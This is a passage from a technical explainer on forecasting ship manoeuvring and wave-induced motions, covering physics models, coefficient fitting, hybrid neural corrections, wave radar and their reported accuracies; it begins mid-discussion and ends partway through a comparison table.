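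The session's tasks include designing a reporting template and deciding which data it should collect. If the template includes a ship's predicted and actual motions, IMO could have some basis for setting numerical requirements in the mandatory Code. If it collects only incidents and equipment failures, the drafters will have little evidence for choosing a forecast horizon or an acceptable error rate. DNV notes that IMO may adopt the mandatory Code before the experience-building phase is complete.

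## How is a ship's response to rudder and engine predicted?

The simplest useful forecast of a turn comes from a single equation, which the Japanese naval architect Kensaku Nomoto and colleagues published in 1957:

T r′ + r = K δ

Here δ is the rudder angle in degrees, r is the turn rate in degrees of heading per second, and r′ is how fast the turn rate is changing. The steering gain K is the turn rate that each degree of rudder eventually produces, and the time constant T, in seconds, describes how slowly the ship reaches that rate.

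Take a ship with K = 0.05 per second and T = 30 seconds, on a straight course when the helmsman puts the rudder over to 20 degrees. The turn rate climbs towards K × δ, or 1 degree per second, but after 30 seconds it has reached only 63 per cent of that. If the rudder stays where it is, the heading has changed after t seconds by

ψ = K δ [t − T(1 − e^(−t/T))]

which comes to 11 degrees after 30 seconds and 34 degrees after 60. A ship that responded instantly would have turned 60 degrees in that minute.

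If the forecast uses a K that is 20 per cent too high, the predicted heading is wrong by 2 degrees after 30 seconds, 7 degrees after a minute and 18 degrees after two minutes. The position error grows faster, because the forecast also moves the ship along the wrong heading. Assuming the ship keeps a constant speed of 5 metres a second (about 10 knots) through the turn, the predicted position is off by about 2 metres at 30 seconds, 13 metres at one minute and 71 metres at two. A 20 per cent error in T does less harm, because its heading error levels off at 6 degrees.

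Nomoto's equation has only two numbers to estimate, which helps explain why it is still widely used. But it predicts only the heading. It leaves out the speed a ship loses in a turn, the ship's sideways slide, and the wind.

### Adding up the forces

Fuller models follow three motions at once: surge, sway and yaw. Hatayama, Wakita and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing a hybrid ship maneuvering model*, write the surge equation as

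(m + mₓ) u′ − (m + m_y) v r − x_G m r² = X_hull + X_propeller + X_rudder + X_wind

The left side describes the ship's inertia. The ship has mass m, forward speed u and sideways speed v. As it accelerates, it pushes water along, which makes it behave as if it were heavier. This added mass is mₓ in the forward direction and m_y in the sideways direction. The distance from midships to the centre of gravity is x_G, and r is now in radians per second. The right side gives the forces along the ship. The same four sources appear in the sway equation as sideways forces and in the yaw equation as turning moments.

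The hull term covers the water's resistance to forward motion and the large sideways force that arises when the ship moves through the water at an angle, as it does in any turn. The propeller term gives thrust, which depends on the propeller's revolutions and on how fast water is already flowing into it. The rudder produces sideways force like a wing. On the Suzaku, an 83-metre container ship, the rudder has an area of about 5.8 square metres and sits about 40 metres behind midships, which gives its force a long lever arm for turning the ship. That force grows with the square of the water's speed past the rudder, so halving the speed reduces the force to a quarter. Wind force also grows with the square of the wind speed, and it depends on how much of the ship is above the water.

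Mathioudakis, Papandreou and colleagues (2025) modelled the Suzaku in *Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model*. They add the current's velocity to the ship's velocity instead of treating the current as a force. A half-knot current therefore carries the ship over the seabed at half a knot, in addition to any motion from its rudder and propeller.

A forecasting program starts from the ship's present position, heading and speeds. It calculates the forces on the ship and the accelerations they cause, works out the ship's state one second later, and repeats the calculation from there. A two-minute forecast takes 120 steps, and errors in each step carry over into the later ones.

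Mathioudakis and colleagues compared their model with recordings from several dozen of the Suzaku's voyages, cut into two-minute tracks. In four example tracks, the average distance between predicted and actual position was 2.4, 12.1, 30.2 and 50.0 metres. They rate the vast majority of tracks as optimal or satisfactory but give no count. The model did well at large rudder angles such as 35 degrees and worst at around 10 degrees, where it tended to predict a sharper turn than the ship made. This weakness matters because ordinary course changes use small angles much more often than hard-over ones. The weather inputs were reconstructed after the voyages, so a ship forecasting live would not have them.

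### Where the coefficients come from

Each force term contains coefficients that differ from ship to ship. Designers traditionally get them by towing a scale model through a tank and measuring the forces on it, or by using formulas based on the hull's dimensions. Engineers can also estimate the coefficients from a ship that is already sailing. They record a turning circle or a zigzag, in which the helmsman swings the rudder from side to side, and search for the coefficients that best reproduce the recorded track. *Hybrid Physics-ML Modeling for Marine Vehicle Maneuvering Motions* (2024) argues that navigation data is preferable because the method works on the full-size ship and can keep the model up to date.

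Several sets of coefficients may fit the same recording. When a ship turns, its sideways speed and turn rate rise together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them caused a given force. The fitted value of one coefficient may be too large and another too small, and the errors cancel until the ship moves differently than it did in the recording.

*Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026) shows that a model fitted to one manoeuvre can predict others badly. The study used manoeuvres from a detailed computer simulation of the water flow and fitted the model to a single zigzag with 35 degrees of rudder. With ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, the model had an error of 59.6 per cent in the first overshoot, which is how far the ship keeps swinging after the rudder reverses. Methods that penalise extreme coefficients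 did better, but the best of them was still off by 33.9 per cent. In a turning circle, the least-squares model predicted the width of the first half-turn to within 4 per cent but the diameter of the steady circle with an error of 29.7 per cent, which a check that stopped after half a turn would have missed.

One remedy is to limit which parameters the fit can change. Papandreou, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Data-Driven Ship Dynamics Model*, kept the calculated hull coefficients and adjusted only 11 parameters for the propeller, rudder and resistance. They also imposed physical rules, such as that resistance must rise with speed. For two container ships, the predicted tracks came 52 and 58 per cent closer to simulated reference tracks on a combined measure of position, heading and speed. Because the reference tracks were simulated, the result provides little evidence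 about real ships. Suyama (2023), in *Parameter fine-tuning method for MMG model using real-scale ship data*, applied a similar idea to measurements from a real ship.

Another option is to estimate how uncertain the model's coefficients are. In *Robust vessel maneuvering modelling using set-membership identification*, Dhyani, Tsolakis and colleagues (2026) used measurements from a full-size catamaran. They assumed that sensor errors never exceed a stated bound and discarded every combination of their 27 coefficients that the measurements ruled out. This gives a best estimate and a range for each coefficient, though the ranges are valid only if the sensor errors stay within that bound. Their model was up to 26.5 per cent more accurate than those from existing methods. The ranges may prove more useful than the accuracy, because a program could run the forecast with several plausible sets of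 coefficients and measure how far the predicted tracks spread.

### The same ship on a different day

However good the fit, coefficients describe the ship as it was during the trial, and they change with its loading. *Experimental and numerical investigation of free-running turning manoeuvres in extreme shallow water* (Döscher, Böttner and Abdel-Maksoud, 2026) gives figures for a 355-metre container ship design. At a draught of 12.5 metres instead of 14.5, the ship's displacement, and therefore its mass, is 17 per cent lower. Less of the hull is under water, and more of it is exposed to the wind.

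Döscher and colleagues tested a 1:60 model of this ship in a tank at several depths. As the water became shallower, the model's steady turns got wider, and the difference between turning to port and to starboard reversed. But the start of the turn became slightly quicker as the depth fell from 1.20 to 1.15 times the draught, then much slower at 1.10 times. For the full-size ship at its deeper draught, going from 1.15 to 1.10 means losing about 70 centimetres of water under the keel. A falling tide could lower the water that much within an hour or two, and a forecast with a fixed set of coefficients would miss the change in the ship's response.

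Many of the formulas work less well at low speed because they assume that the ship is moving mostly forwards. During berthing, it may slide sideways or run its propeller in reverse while still moving ahead. Mathioudakis and colleagues note that their type of model can fail at speeds near zero. Waves slow the ship and push its bow off course, but the Suzaku model includes only the slowing, and only for waves within 45 degrees of the bow. It would therefore predict no wave effect on the track in the earlier stern-sea example.

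A ship could keep re-estimating its model's coefficients while under way. *Experimental Evaluation of Unberthing Manoeuvre Control Using an Online Estimation Model* describes a trial of this approach under actual sea conditions, with a ship leaving its berth. The approach should suit slow changes such as a fouled hull or a new cargo, but it seems less suited to a sudden shoal, because the estimates can adjust to shallow water only once the ship is in it.

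### Drawing the track before the turn

Navigators already have simpler predictions on their screens. A speed vector is a straight line showing where the ship would be in, for example, three minutes at its present speed and direction. A static path prediction bends that line into an arc by assuming that the present turn rate will continue. Both work well in steady motion but badly just after a change. For the ship in the Nomoto example, both show a straight line at the moment the rudder moves, although the ship will have turned 34 degrees a minute later. Thirty seconds into the turn, the arc predicts another 19 degrees in the next half-minute, but the ship will turn 23.

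More elaborate methods also fail to account for a rudder order that has yet to take effect if they start only from the ship's present motion, however well they estimate it. *Pivot point estimation based advanced ship predictor evaluation with vessel maneuvers* (2025), for example, estimates the point about which a ship is turning and uses it to project the track. In sea trials with the Norwegian research vessel Ymir, the study found the estimates adequate for real navigation.

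Fast-time simulation predicts a ship's response to a rudder or engine order by running a full manoeuvring model much faster than real time, and draws the result on the electronic chart. Benedict, Baldauf and Kirchhoff describe SAMMON, a system from the German university Hochschule Wismar, in *Manoeuvring Prediction for Safe and Efficient Ship Handling*. It simulates up to 20 minutes of manoeuvring in one second on an ordinary computer. As the navigator moves the controls, a row of ship outlines on the chart shifts to show where the ship would go. The system can also draw the next manoeuvre, starting from the predicted end of the current one. On the approach to a turning basin in Rostock, for example, the navigator can see how applying 3 degrees of rudder now would shift the later turn.

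The same model can produce simple rules for bridges without such a display. *Manoeuvring Prediction Technologies in Ship Handling for Training and Use On-Board* (Benedict, Baldauf and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated 245-metre cruise ship that needs 1,600 metres to stop from 22 knots with its engines full astern. At 22 knots it would cover that distance in under two and a half minutes, so a navigator who sets the speed vector to three minutes can read its length as the stopping distance plus some margin.

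Most of the experience with SAMMON comes from training simulators, where the forecast may use much the same equations as the simulated ship. Good agreement is therefore to be expected and is no guide to accuracy on a real ship. Calculating a track a thousand times faster than real time doesn't make it more accurate either, because a wrong coefficient still gives a wrong track. The speed could, however, let a collision avoidance system try many possible manoeuvres before choosing one.

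### Correcting the physics with a learned model

If a physical model keeps making similar mistakes, a neural network might learn to predict them. Skulstad, Li and colleagues tried this in *A Hybrid Approach to Motion Prediction for Ship Docking* (2020), using recordings from the Gunnerus, a 29-metre Norwegian research vessel. They trained the network on the first 68 of 88 dockings, made at 15 places along the west coast of Norway, and tested it on the last 20. Each second, a physical model predicted the ship's position over the next 30 seconds. The network used the vessel's motions, thruster settings and the wind to predict that model's error, and the program added the two predictions together.

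For forecasts 30 seconds ahead, this hybrid cut the average position error from 8.9 metres to 4.7, about half the vessel's breadth. Much of the remaining error came from factors that the physical model could not account for. The vessel had no current sensor, and the river flowing past the dock in Trondheim alone caused a steady 5-metre error in the physical model's forecasts. The program also had no information about what the operator would do next, so its forecasts kept the thruster settings constant. In three of the 20 test dockings, the hybrid's error was only slightly below the physical model's average. Two of those were at a dock that was not in the network's training data, and the third was at a dock that appeared there only once.

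A year later the team looked at a case in which the future commands are known because there are none. For Skulstad, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Co-operative Hybrid Model For Ship Motion Prediction*, the crew of the Gunnerus switched off the thrusters while the vessel was holding its position outside Trondheim, as if the power had failed. The task was to predict its drift over the next minute. This time the network corrected the physical model's accelerations, having trained on the 50 minutes before the shutdown. The researchers started a new forecast every second and averaged the errors at the end of each minute:

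| Error after 60 seconds | Physical model, first 5 forecasts | Hybrid, first 5 forecasts | Physical model, first 20 forecasts | Hybrid, first 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.12 m | 0.70 m | 1.78 m | 2.93 m |
| East | 1.79 m | 0.99 m | 1.67 m | 2.41 m |
| Heading | 1.49° | 0.73° | 0.95° | 1.71° |

The hybrid was clearly more accurate than the physical model at first but less accurate over the longer run, even though the last forecast started only 19 seconds after the first. By then the vessel was drifting faster than it had at any time in the training data, and the network's corrections were making the forecasts worse, while the physical model improved as the drift steadied. The test covered a single shutdown in light wind and small waves, and the researchers made the forecasts afterwards from recordings. Still, an uncrewed ship would especially need a drift forecast during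 a power failure, and few ships will have much training data from real failures.

Hatayama and colleagues designed their 2026 hybrid model to address this problem. Their network adds forces to the physical model, and its training penalises any correction larger than 20 per cent of the physical force. They chose that figure because standard physical models are typically wrong by 2 to 6 per cent in steady turns but by around 20 per cent in zigzags. The program also compares each new situation with the training data and switches the correction off if they differ too much. When the Gunnerus was drifting, a similar switch might have returned the forecast to the physical model in time.

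The tests used a 3-metre scale model of a large tanker on a pond. On average, the hybrid reduced errors by 30 to 40 per cent compared with the physics-based model. Including the physics helped when the training data contained no irregular manoeuvres. In predicting forward speed over 30 seconds of such a manoeuvre, a network alone had a typical error of 0.034 metres a second, compared with 0.021 for the physics-based model and 0.020 for the hybrid. In a sharp zigzag over 100 seconds, however, the hybrid's forward-speed error was larger than the physics-based model's, even with the fuller training data.

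Small model ships also respond faster than large ships. By the usual scaling rule, 30 seconds on the pond corresponds to about five minutes for the real tanker, so these forecasts are long at full scale. But they used the recorded rudder, propeller and wind values throughout, and at sea all three would have to be assumed. The full-scale results from 2025 and 2026, for the Suzaku, the catamaran and the Ymir, come from other kinds of prediction model.

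### Errors at 30 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes

The figures below are rough estimates of how the position error from different mistakes grows for the ship in the Nomoto example, moving at 5 metres a second. These simple calculations again ignore sideways slide and the speed lost in the turn.

| Mistake in the forecast | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current wrong by half a knot | 8 m | 31 m | 154 m |
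| Speed through the water wrong by 2 per cent | 3 m | 12 m | 60 m |
| K too high by 20 per cent, in a continuous 20-degree rudder turn | 2 m | 71 m | The turn would normally be over |
| An unexpected 20-degree rudder order at the start | 10 m | 365 m | Depends on the orders that follow |

In a forecast 30 seconds ahead, the ship has barely begun to respond to its rudder, so the coefficients in the ship model hardly matter. The forecast depends mainly on accurate measurements of the ship's present speed, heading and drift, and on knowing the current. This accuracy is especially important near a dock, where an error of a few metres could mean touching it.

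Two minutes into a forecast, a turn has had time to develop, and errors in the model's coefficients matter more than a moderate error in the current. Shallow water, unusual loading and a model's weakness at small rudder angles all reduce accuracy at this point. An unexpected rudder or engine order causes a larger error than any of these, though a ship that steers itself should encounter one only when it has to change its plan, for example to avoid another vessel.

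At ten minutes, the ship has usually finished its turn and an autopilot is holding the new heading, so the error from K stops growing. The current still pushes the ship, however, and both current and wind may change along the route. The full-scale measurements of position error on the Gunnerus and the Suzaku cover forecasts of up to two minutes, so the error of a ten-minute forecast can so far only be estimated with arithmetic of this kind.

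## How are a ship's motions in waves predicted?

A forecast of a turn starts from a known rudder or engine order, but a wave-by-wave forecast of roll, pitch or heave depends on waves that have not yet reached the ship. Engineers can either measure the approaching waves and calculate how the ship will respond, or ignore the waves and extend the pattern of the ship's recent motion. Measuring the waves has given useful forecasts one to two minutes ahead at sea, but it requires a suitable radar and a good model of the ship. Extending the motion needs only a motion sensor and usually works for a few seconds to a few wave cycles ahead.

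### Measuring waves with a ship's radar

WaMoS II, a system from the German company OceanWaveS, measures waves using the radar echoes from the sea surface that navigators normally treat as clutter. The echoes come from wind ripples about 1.6 centimetres long, and longer waves show up as bright and dark bands as they pass beneath the ripples. The software takes a series of 32 or 64 radar images, keeps the patterns that move as water waves should, and converts them into a map of surface height.

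Hilmer and Thornhill's *Deterministic Wave Predictions from the WaMoS II* gives the radar's usual range as 1 to 4 kilometres. The wind must be at least about 3 metres a second to raise the ripples, and the waves generally have to be at least half a metre high. When there is no wind, an old swell could therefore rock a ship heavily while the radar picks up little of it. The system also provides no wave heights within about 300 metres of the ship, and the mast or superstructure may block its view astern.

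Hilmer and Thornhill compared the radar's map with readings from a wave buoy in the North Atlantic in 2012, in waves of 2 to 6 metres. The two instruments' positions and clocks did not quite agree, so they searched for the shift in place and time that gave the best match. The best match fell within 50 metres of the buoy's expected position in only 27 per cent of 527 comparisons. In those cases, the radar accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the buoy's readings on average, though searching for the best match inflates this figure.

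Small position errors can greatly affect a wave prediction. A 9-second wave is 126 metres long, so an error of 14 metres shifts the predicted wave by a ninth of a cycle. That shift alone lowers the correlation between the predicted and actual wave to 0.77. Correlation measures how well two curves agree in timing and shape. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

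Other instruments also have drawbacks. A buoy measures the surface at one point, and a moving ship soon leaves it behind. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could also map the waves. *Phase-resolved ocean wave forecast with ensemble-based data assimilation* (2020) cites a method for a lidar camera, but the method's developers worked with simulated data.

Another ship can also serve as a wave sensor. In *Phase-Resolved Wave Prediction using Ship Motion Measurements*, Wermbter, Serr and Abdel-Maksoud (2025) simulated barges 19 and 122 metres long and used the motion of the leading barges to predict the waves behind them. The forecasts extended at most 10 seconds ahead, and the practical limit was about one roll period. Short, slow waves gave the most warning, but they hardly moved the larger barge, so they were hard to infer from its motion.

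### How much warning can a radar give?

The limit comes from the speed at which wave energy travels, which is slower than the crests. In deep water, a wave's frequency ω and its wavenumber k (2π divided by its length) satisfy ω² = gk. The crests move at ω/k and the energy at dω/dk, so in metres a second

crest speed = gT/2π ≈ 1.56 T

energy speed = gT/4π ≈ 0.78 T

where T is the wave period in seconds. The difference is visible in a group of swells. Crests appear at the back of the group, run forward through it and die out at the front, while the group itself moves at half their speed.

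For waves coming from straight ahead, the warning time is therefore

t = R / (0.78 T + V)

where R is how far ahead the radar can measure and V is the ship's speed. With a range of 3 kilometres and 14-second waves, whose energy travels at 10.9 metres a second, a stationary ship gets about 275 seconds of warning. A ship steaming into the waves at 6 metres a second (about 12 knots) gets 177. If the radar reaches only 1 kilometre, the moving ship gets 59.

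Long waves limit how far ahead the forecast can reach because their energy travels fastest. If the same sea also contains 7-second waves, the moving ship has 262 seconds of warning of those. Its forecast would lose the swell after 177 seconds but keep the shorter waves for another 85 seconds. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of the wave energy can be missing before they consider a forecast invalid. Serr, Wedler and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven, non-linear ship response prediction based on time series*, treat the waves as predictable while less than 15 per cent of their energy is missing.

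When waves come from behind, the radar may have to measure the water ahead of the ship to forecast the waves it will meet in a few minutes. In the earlier stern-sea example, the crests overtake the ship, but their energy travels at only 7 metres a second. The ship moves along their path at about 9, so it overtakes the energy. Swell with a period longer than about 11 seconds would still have to be measured astern, because its energy travels faster than the ship, and the superstructure may block the radar's view there.

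### From waves to rolling and pitching

The next step is to convert the predicted waves into motions. Engineers describe an irregular sea as the sum of many regular waves, each with its own height, frequency and direction. For each of these, a *response function* gives the size of the ship's motion per metre of wave and how far the motion leads or lags the wave. The forecast of roll, for instance, is

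roll(t) = Σ Rₙ aₙ cos(ωₑₙ t + εₙ + φₙ)

Here aₙ is the amplitude of the nth wave, εₙ its phase and ωₑₙ its encounter frequency, while Rₙ and φₙ come from the response function. If a wave has an amplitude of 1.5 metres and the ship rolls 2 degrees per metre at its encounter frequency, the wave contributes 3 degrees of roll. The program adds up the contributions. It can also do this for a course the ship has not yet taken by using the response function for the new heading.

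Heave is often the easiest motion to predict from the waves. In waves much longer than the ship, the hull rises and falls with the water, so the response is close to one metre of heave per metre of wave amplitude. Roll is harder because the response has a sharp peak near the natural roll period. If the crew's figure for GM is wrong, the program puts that peak at the wrong period and would predict the wrong roll even from a perfect wave forecast.

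This method assumes that waves pass through each other unchanged and that doubling a wave's height doubles the ship's motion. *Machine learning for phase-resolved reconstruction of nonlinear ocean wave surface elevations* (2023) states that such linear wave forecasts become less accurate in steep waves and over longer forecast periods. More complete wave models exist, but the time they take to run reduces how far in advance they can warn of a ship's motion.

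Serr and colleagues tried to get the accuracy without the computing time by training neural networks to convert waves into motions. They trained the networks on 4,000 simulated three-minute sea states for a 161-metre chemical tanker, stationary in head waves, and tested them on 1,000 others and on a 1:70 model in a Berlin test basin. The networks took about 0.02 seconds to calculate three minutes of heave, pitch and bending in the hull. But they needed the wave profile at the middle of the ship for the whole three minutes, so a ship would still need a wave forecast to use them.

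In an ordinary 3-metre sea in the basin, the calculated motions were close to the measured ones. The team then reproduced the New Year wave, a freak wave with a crest 18.5 metres high. The networks underestimated the peak motions and bending by about 30 per cent, probably because the training data contained nothing that large. The slower program that had generated the training data was accurate for the same wave.

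### Trials at sea

The most detailed full-scale figures come from Golden Arrow, a trial that the UK Ministry of Defence supported off western Scotland in November 2014. In *Sea Trial on Deterministic Sea Waves Prediction Using Wave-Profiling Radar*, Al-Ani, Belmont and Christmas used WaMoS II data from a 90-metre ship to test a forecasting method they had developed at the University of Exeter. They studied the hour with the highest waves, when swells with periods of 11 and 13 seconds were arriving from two directions and the ship was manoeuvring slowly.

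The average correlation between predicted and measured waves was about 0.95 over forecasts of 30 seconds, 0.92 over one minute and 0.85 over two. Those averages include the first seconds of every forecast, which are easy to predict. For single moments more than 120 seconds ahead, the researchers found the correlation "rather poor". Part of the decline may come from how they chose where to test. They defined the predictable area as if new waves entered it at 5 metres a second, but the energy of 13-second waves travels at about 10, so some of the waves they tried to predict may never have been inside the measured area.

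The forecasts also got worse during four periods, which totalled roughly 18 minutes of the hour. Some of these coincided with changes in the ship's speed or heading, which may have caused errors in locating the radar images. Al-Ani and colleagues argue that the drops in accuracy develop slowly enough for operators to notice them. That helps a ship waiting to launch a boat, but a ship turning to avoid another vessel could lose its forecast while it needs it.

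The trial is weaker evidence about ship motion than about waves. The team used the same radar to make the forecasts and to check them, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to both. The only independent check came from the ship's motion sensor, which sat 14 metres forward of the nominal centre, so its heave readings also included some of the ship's other motions. The team used the predicted wave height as the predicted heave and called the agreement surprisingly good for such a crude test.

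Most trials of actual motion forecasts have involved the companies that sell them. In *Reducing operational risks by on-board phase resolved prediction*, Naaijen, Roozen and Huijsmans (2016) report correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 in the North Sea for a vessel that services offshore oil and gas wells. Roozen worked at Next Ocean, which develops such a system, and the other two at TU Delft. In *Validation of a deterministic wave and ship motion prediction system* (Naaijen, van Oosten and colleagues, 2018), Next Ocean's system showed "good agreements" on a 42-metre patrol vessel near the Dutch coast. Serr and colleagues mention an earlier industry project that forecast up to 120 seconds ahead at full scale, in mild seas.

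The Norwegian company Miros gives errors in metres and degrees, which are more useful to a ship's operator. According to Offshore Energy's *Proving radar-based wave and vessel motion prediction in real offshore conditions*, Miros's 30-second heave forecasts for one offshore vessel had a correlation of 0.94 and a typical error of 0.59 metres. The significant wave height was 4.7 metres, in conditions the article describes as calm. On another vessel, in confused 3.5-metre waves and some rain, roll forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 and a typical error of 1.1 degrees. Miros chose both examples from longer records.

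These correlations still allow large errors. At 0.9, the typical error is about 45 per cent of the typical motion, even if the forecast gets the overall size of the motion right. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the forecast motions are the right size, so a forecast that halved every roll could still score 1. The Miros heave figures may reflect an error of this sort. With a significant wave height of 4.7 metres, the water surface typically departs from its average level by about 1.2 metres. If the vessel heaved about as much as the water, a correlation of 0.94 would imply an error of about 0.4 metres. The reported error of 0.59 metres suggests that the forecast also misjudged the size of the heave, unless the vessel moved much more than the water around it.

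The US Navy has also tested wave-radar forecasting at sea. Its research office, ONR, described a planned system with a prediction window of up to five minutes. Marine Link reports sea tests, including transfers between ships lying side by side, and a commercial version named FutureWaves. The article includes operators' feedback on the display but no accuracy figures.

The technology is nevertheless in commercial use. Energy Global's *NextOcean to outfit ESVAGT NJORD with its wavepredictor technology* reports that NextOcean planned to install its radar and software on an offshore wind service vessel in August 2026. Roozen, now NextOcean's chief executive, says the system lets officers judge crew transfers using predictions and "not by feel alone". This is an easier use than steering a ship with no crew aboard, because an officer on the vessel can still call off a transfer if the forecast looks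 wrong.

### Extending the ship's own motion

A program can forecast a ship's roll a short time ahead without wave radar, because a roll does not stop at once. One method uses the *autocorrelation function*, which measures how closely the motion resembles itself after a given delay. To calculate it, the program shifts a copy of the roll record by some number of seconds and correlates it with the original. For a ship that completes a roll every 25 seconds, the correlation is strongly negative at a shift of 12 or 13 seconds, when the ship is leaning the other way, and strongly positive at 25. These values determine how much weight each recent measurement gets in the forecast.

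An *autoregressive* model does much the same thing with a recurring sum:

xₜ₊₁ = a₁xₜ + a₂xₜ₋₁ + a₃xₜ₋₂ + …

The program fits the weights a₁, a₂ and so on to the recent record, predicts the next value, adds it to the record and repeats. A neural network can replace the weighted sum with a more complicated rule, but it still uses only the past motion.

A ship's past motions contain little information about waves that have not reached it. The energy of the 9-second waves that will hit a stationary ship in one minute is still about 420 metres away. Until it arrives, the ship's present roll gradually dies out, and so does the part of the motion that a program can predict from its past motions.

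How quickly a forecast loses accuracy depends on damping. If a ship's roll damping is 5 per cent of the level that would just stop it swinging past upright, and the incoming waves are completely random, the best possible forecast has a correlation with the true roll of 0.73 after one cycle, 0.53 after two and 0.39 after three. By the third cycle, the typical error is 92 per cent of the typical roll, so the forecast is hardly better than always predicting that the ship will be upright. Heave and pitch usually die out faster. With 25 per cent damping, the correlation is about 0.2 after one cycle. Forecasts can stay accurate for longer in a regular swell, because each wave resembles the one before.

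Published prediction horizons fit this pattern. Serr and colleagues list two methods from 1981 that predicted motions 2 to 5 seconds ahead and a later neural network that predicted roll 7 seconds ahead. The longest horizon they mention is 50 seconds, for a moored barge in head waves, using a method trained on data from model tests in a single sea state.

*Response predictions using the observed autocorrelation function* (2018) applies the autocorrelation method to operations such as crane lifts and helicopter landings. Choosing how much past motion to use is difficult. A long record may include waves that have since changed, while a short one contains too few cycles to give reliable autocorrelation values at long delays. A study from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), *Real-time Deterministic Prediction of Wave-induced Ship Responses Based on Shorttime Measurements* (2021), corrects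 the short record mathematically, which improved forecasts in model tests and with data from a container ship in service.

None of these methods can predict the effect of a planned turn. The encounter period changes with the ship's heading, so the motion recorded before the turn is a poor basis for predicting the motion after it.

### How a neural forecaster works

*A Hybrid LSTM-UDP Model for Real-Time Motion Prediction and Transmission* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a motion-only forecaster for a 316-metre container ship in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

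1. They begin with 2,000 seconds of heave, pitch and roll, sampled 20 times a second. They filter out fast vibrations, replace outliers and scale each motion to run from 0 to 1.
2. They use 80 per cent of the samples for training and keep the other 20 per cent, or 400 seconds, for testing.
3. They cut each part into overlapping examples. For a 10-second forecast, an example has 100 seconds of past motion as its input and the following 10 seconds as the correct answer. At ten values a second, that is 1,000 numbers in and 100 out.
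4. They train a separate network for each motion. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type that processes a sequence in order and carries a running summary forward. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error.
5. The network predicts each future value directly from the measured past. It does not feed its own predictions back in, so an error at one second doesn't carry over into the next.
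6. In use, the program drops the oldest measurements, adds the newest and makes another forecast every tenth of a second.

Training took an hour and 45 minutes on a laptop, and each forecast took 0.08 seconds. Sending data between the computers initially caused a delay of about 3 seconds, which would have used up half of a 6-second forecast. Better equipment made the delay almost negligible.

The study measures accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average. At 10 knots in 6-metre waves travelling along the ship's length, R² for heave was 0.93 for forecasts 6 seconds ahead and 0.89 for forecasts 10 seconds ahead. At 14 knots in 10-metre waves travelling at an angle to the ship, R² for roll was 0.74 at 6 seconds and 0.71 at 10. An R² of 0.71 means the typical error is 54 per cent of the typical roll. The 10-second forecasts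 missed some of the peaks.

Yu and colleagues say that landing a helicopter on a ship requires a forecast of 6 to 8 seconds and that avoiding danger in waves requires 15. Their forecasts are long enough for the landing but not for avoiding danger. The test was also fairly easy, because it covered only 400 seconds, or about 40 waves, from the same sea and with the same loading as the training data. It is also unclear whether the data came from a real ship, because they describe "real-world motion records" in one place and motion simulations of a ship model in another.

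### Longer forecasts in simulated seas

The longer neural forecasts come mostly from simulation. *Data-driven forecasting of ship motions in waves using machine learning* (Diez, Gaggero and Serani, 2024) used a detailed flow simulation of a naval destroyer in 7-metre waves. The waves came from off the stern at close to the ship's natural roll frequency, where the risk of capsizing is greatest. The paper forecast all six motions and the rudder angle over the next one or three encounter waves, each of which would take roughly 16 seconds to pass the ship at full scale.

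The best network had a typical error of 14 per cent of the typical motion over one wave and 35 per cent over three. Giving a simpler network ten past waves instead of one raised its one-wave error from 20 to 35 per cent, which supports the idea that past motion carries little information about new waves. The data covered only eight simulation runs, 132 waves in all, so there may also have been too little of it for the larger input.

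Diez and colleagues also tried dynamic mode decomposition, which finds the matrix that best turns each recent state of the ship into the next, then applies it repeatedly to forecast later states. They added past values and rates of change to the state to improve the forecasts. Unlike a neural network, the method needs no training beforehand, so a program can refit it as conditions change. They judged both approaches successful and fast enough to run on a ship, but again tested them only in simulated waves.

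Some papers report roll forecasts that look much further ahead. *Short-term ship roll motion prediction* (2024) tests horizons of 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds with data from a professional ship simulator. A simulator may repeat or simplify its waves, so a two-minute forecast in a simulator is no evidence that the same network could predict that far ahead at sea.

Combining a wave forecast with a model fitted to recent motion can also extend the forecast. Hoffman, Vahaji and colleagues did this in *Online Seakeeping Forecast Coupling System Identification With Nonlinear Pseudo Spectral Potential-Flow*, using a simulated box 30 centimetres wide in waves with a period of about 1.2 seconds. About every 1.5 seconds, their program estimates the coefficients of the box's equations of motion from roughly the last eight waves. It then combines these equations with a forecast of the next waves from a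 fast nonlinear solver. The program predicted motion 7.7 seconds ahead, although computing took up 0.8 seconds of that time. The 7.7 seconds cover more than six wave periods, which would be nearly a minute in 9-second waves.

The wave forecast was off by only about 6 per cent, and most of the final error came from the equations of motion. Adding nonlinear terms to those equations didn't help much, and a linear version was more stable, perhaps because the frequent updates made up for the missing terms. The method also worked with a narrower box and with shorter waves. But the simulation supplied the exact surface from which the wave solver started. Hoffman and colleagues say that obtaining this surface from radar remains an important step before the method can be used at sea, and the buoy comparison by Hilmer and Thornhill gives an idea of how hard that is.

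The ship's own motion might help to correct the radar. In *Data Assimilation-based Simultaneous Phase-Resolved Ocean Wave and Ship Motion Forecast* (2025), which also used a two-dimensional simulation, a program continually adjusts its wave forecast to fit the measured heave or roll of a box-shaped ship. These corrections worked almost as well as corrections from direct wave measurements, and using both worked best. The program could also estimate some of the ship's parameters, which would be useful when the loading is uncertain.

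### Comparing the results

| Study | Vessel and waves | Source of data | Horizon | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ani and colleagues | 90 m ship; 11 and 13 s swells | Sea trial, wave radar | 30 to 150 s | Wave correlation 0.95 over 30 s, 0.85 over 2 minutes |
| Naaijen and colleagues (2016) | Well intervention vessel, North Sea | Sea trial, wave radar | Tens of seconds to minutes | Motion correlation 0.8 to 0.9 |
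| Miros, in Offshore Energy | Offshore vessel; 4.7 m waves | Vessel in service, wave radar | 30 s | Heave correlation 0.94, error 0.59 m |
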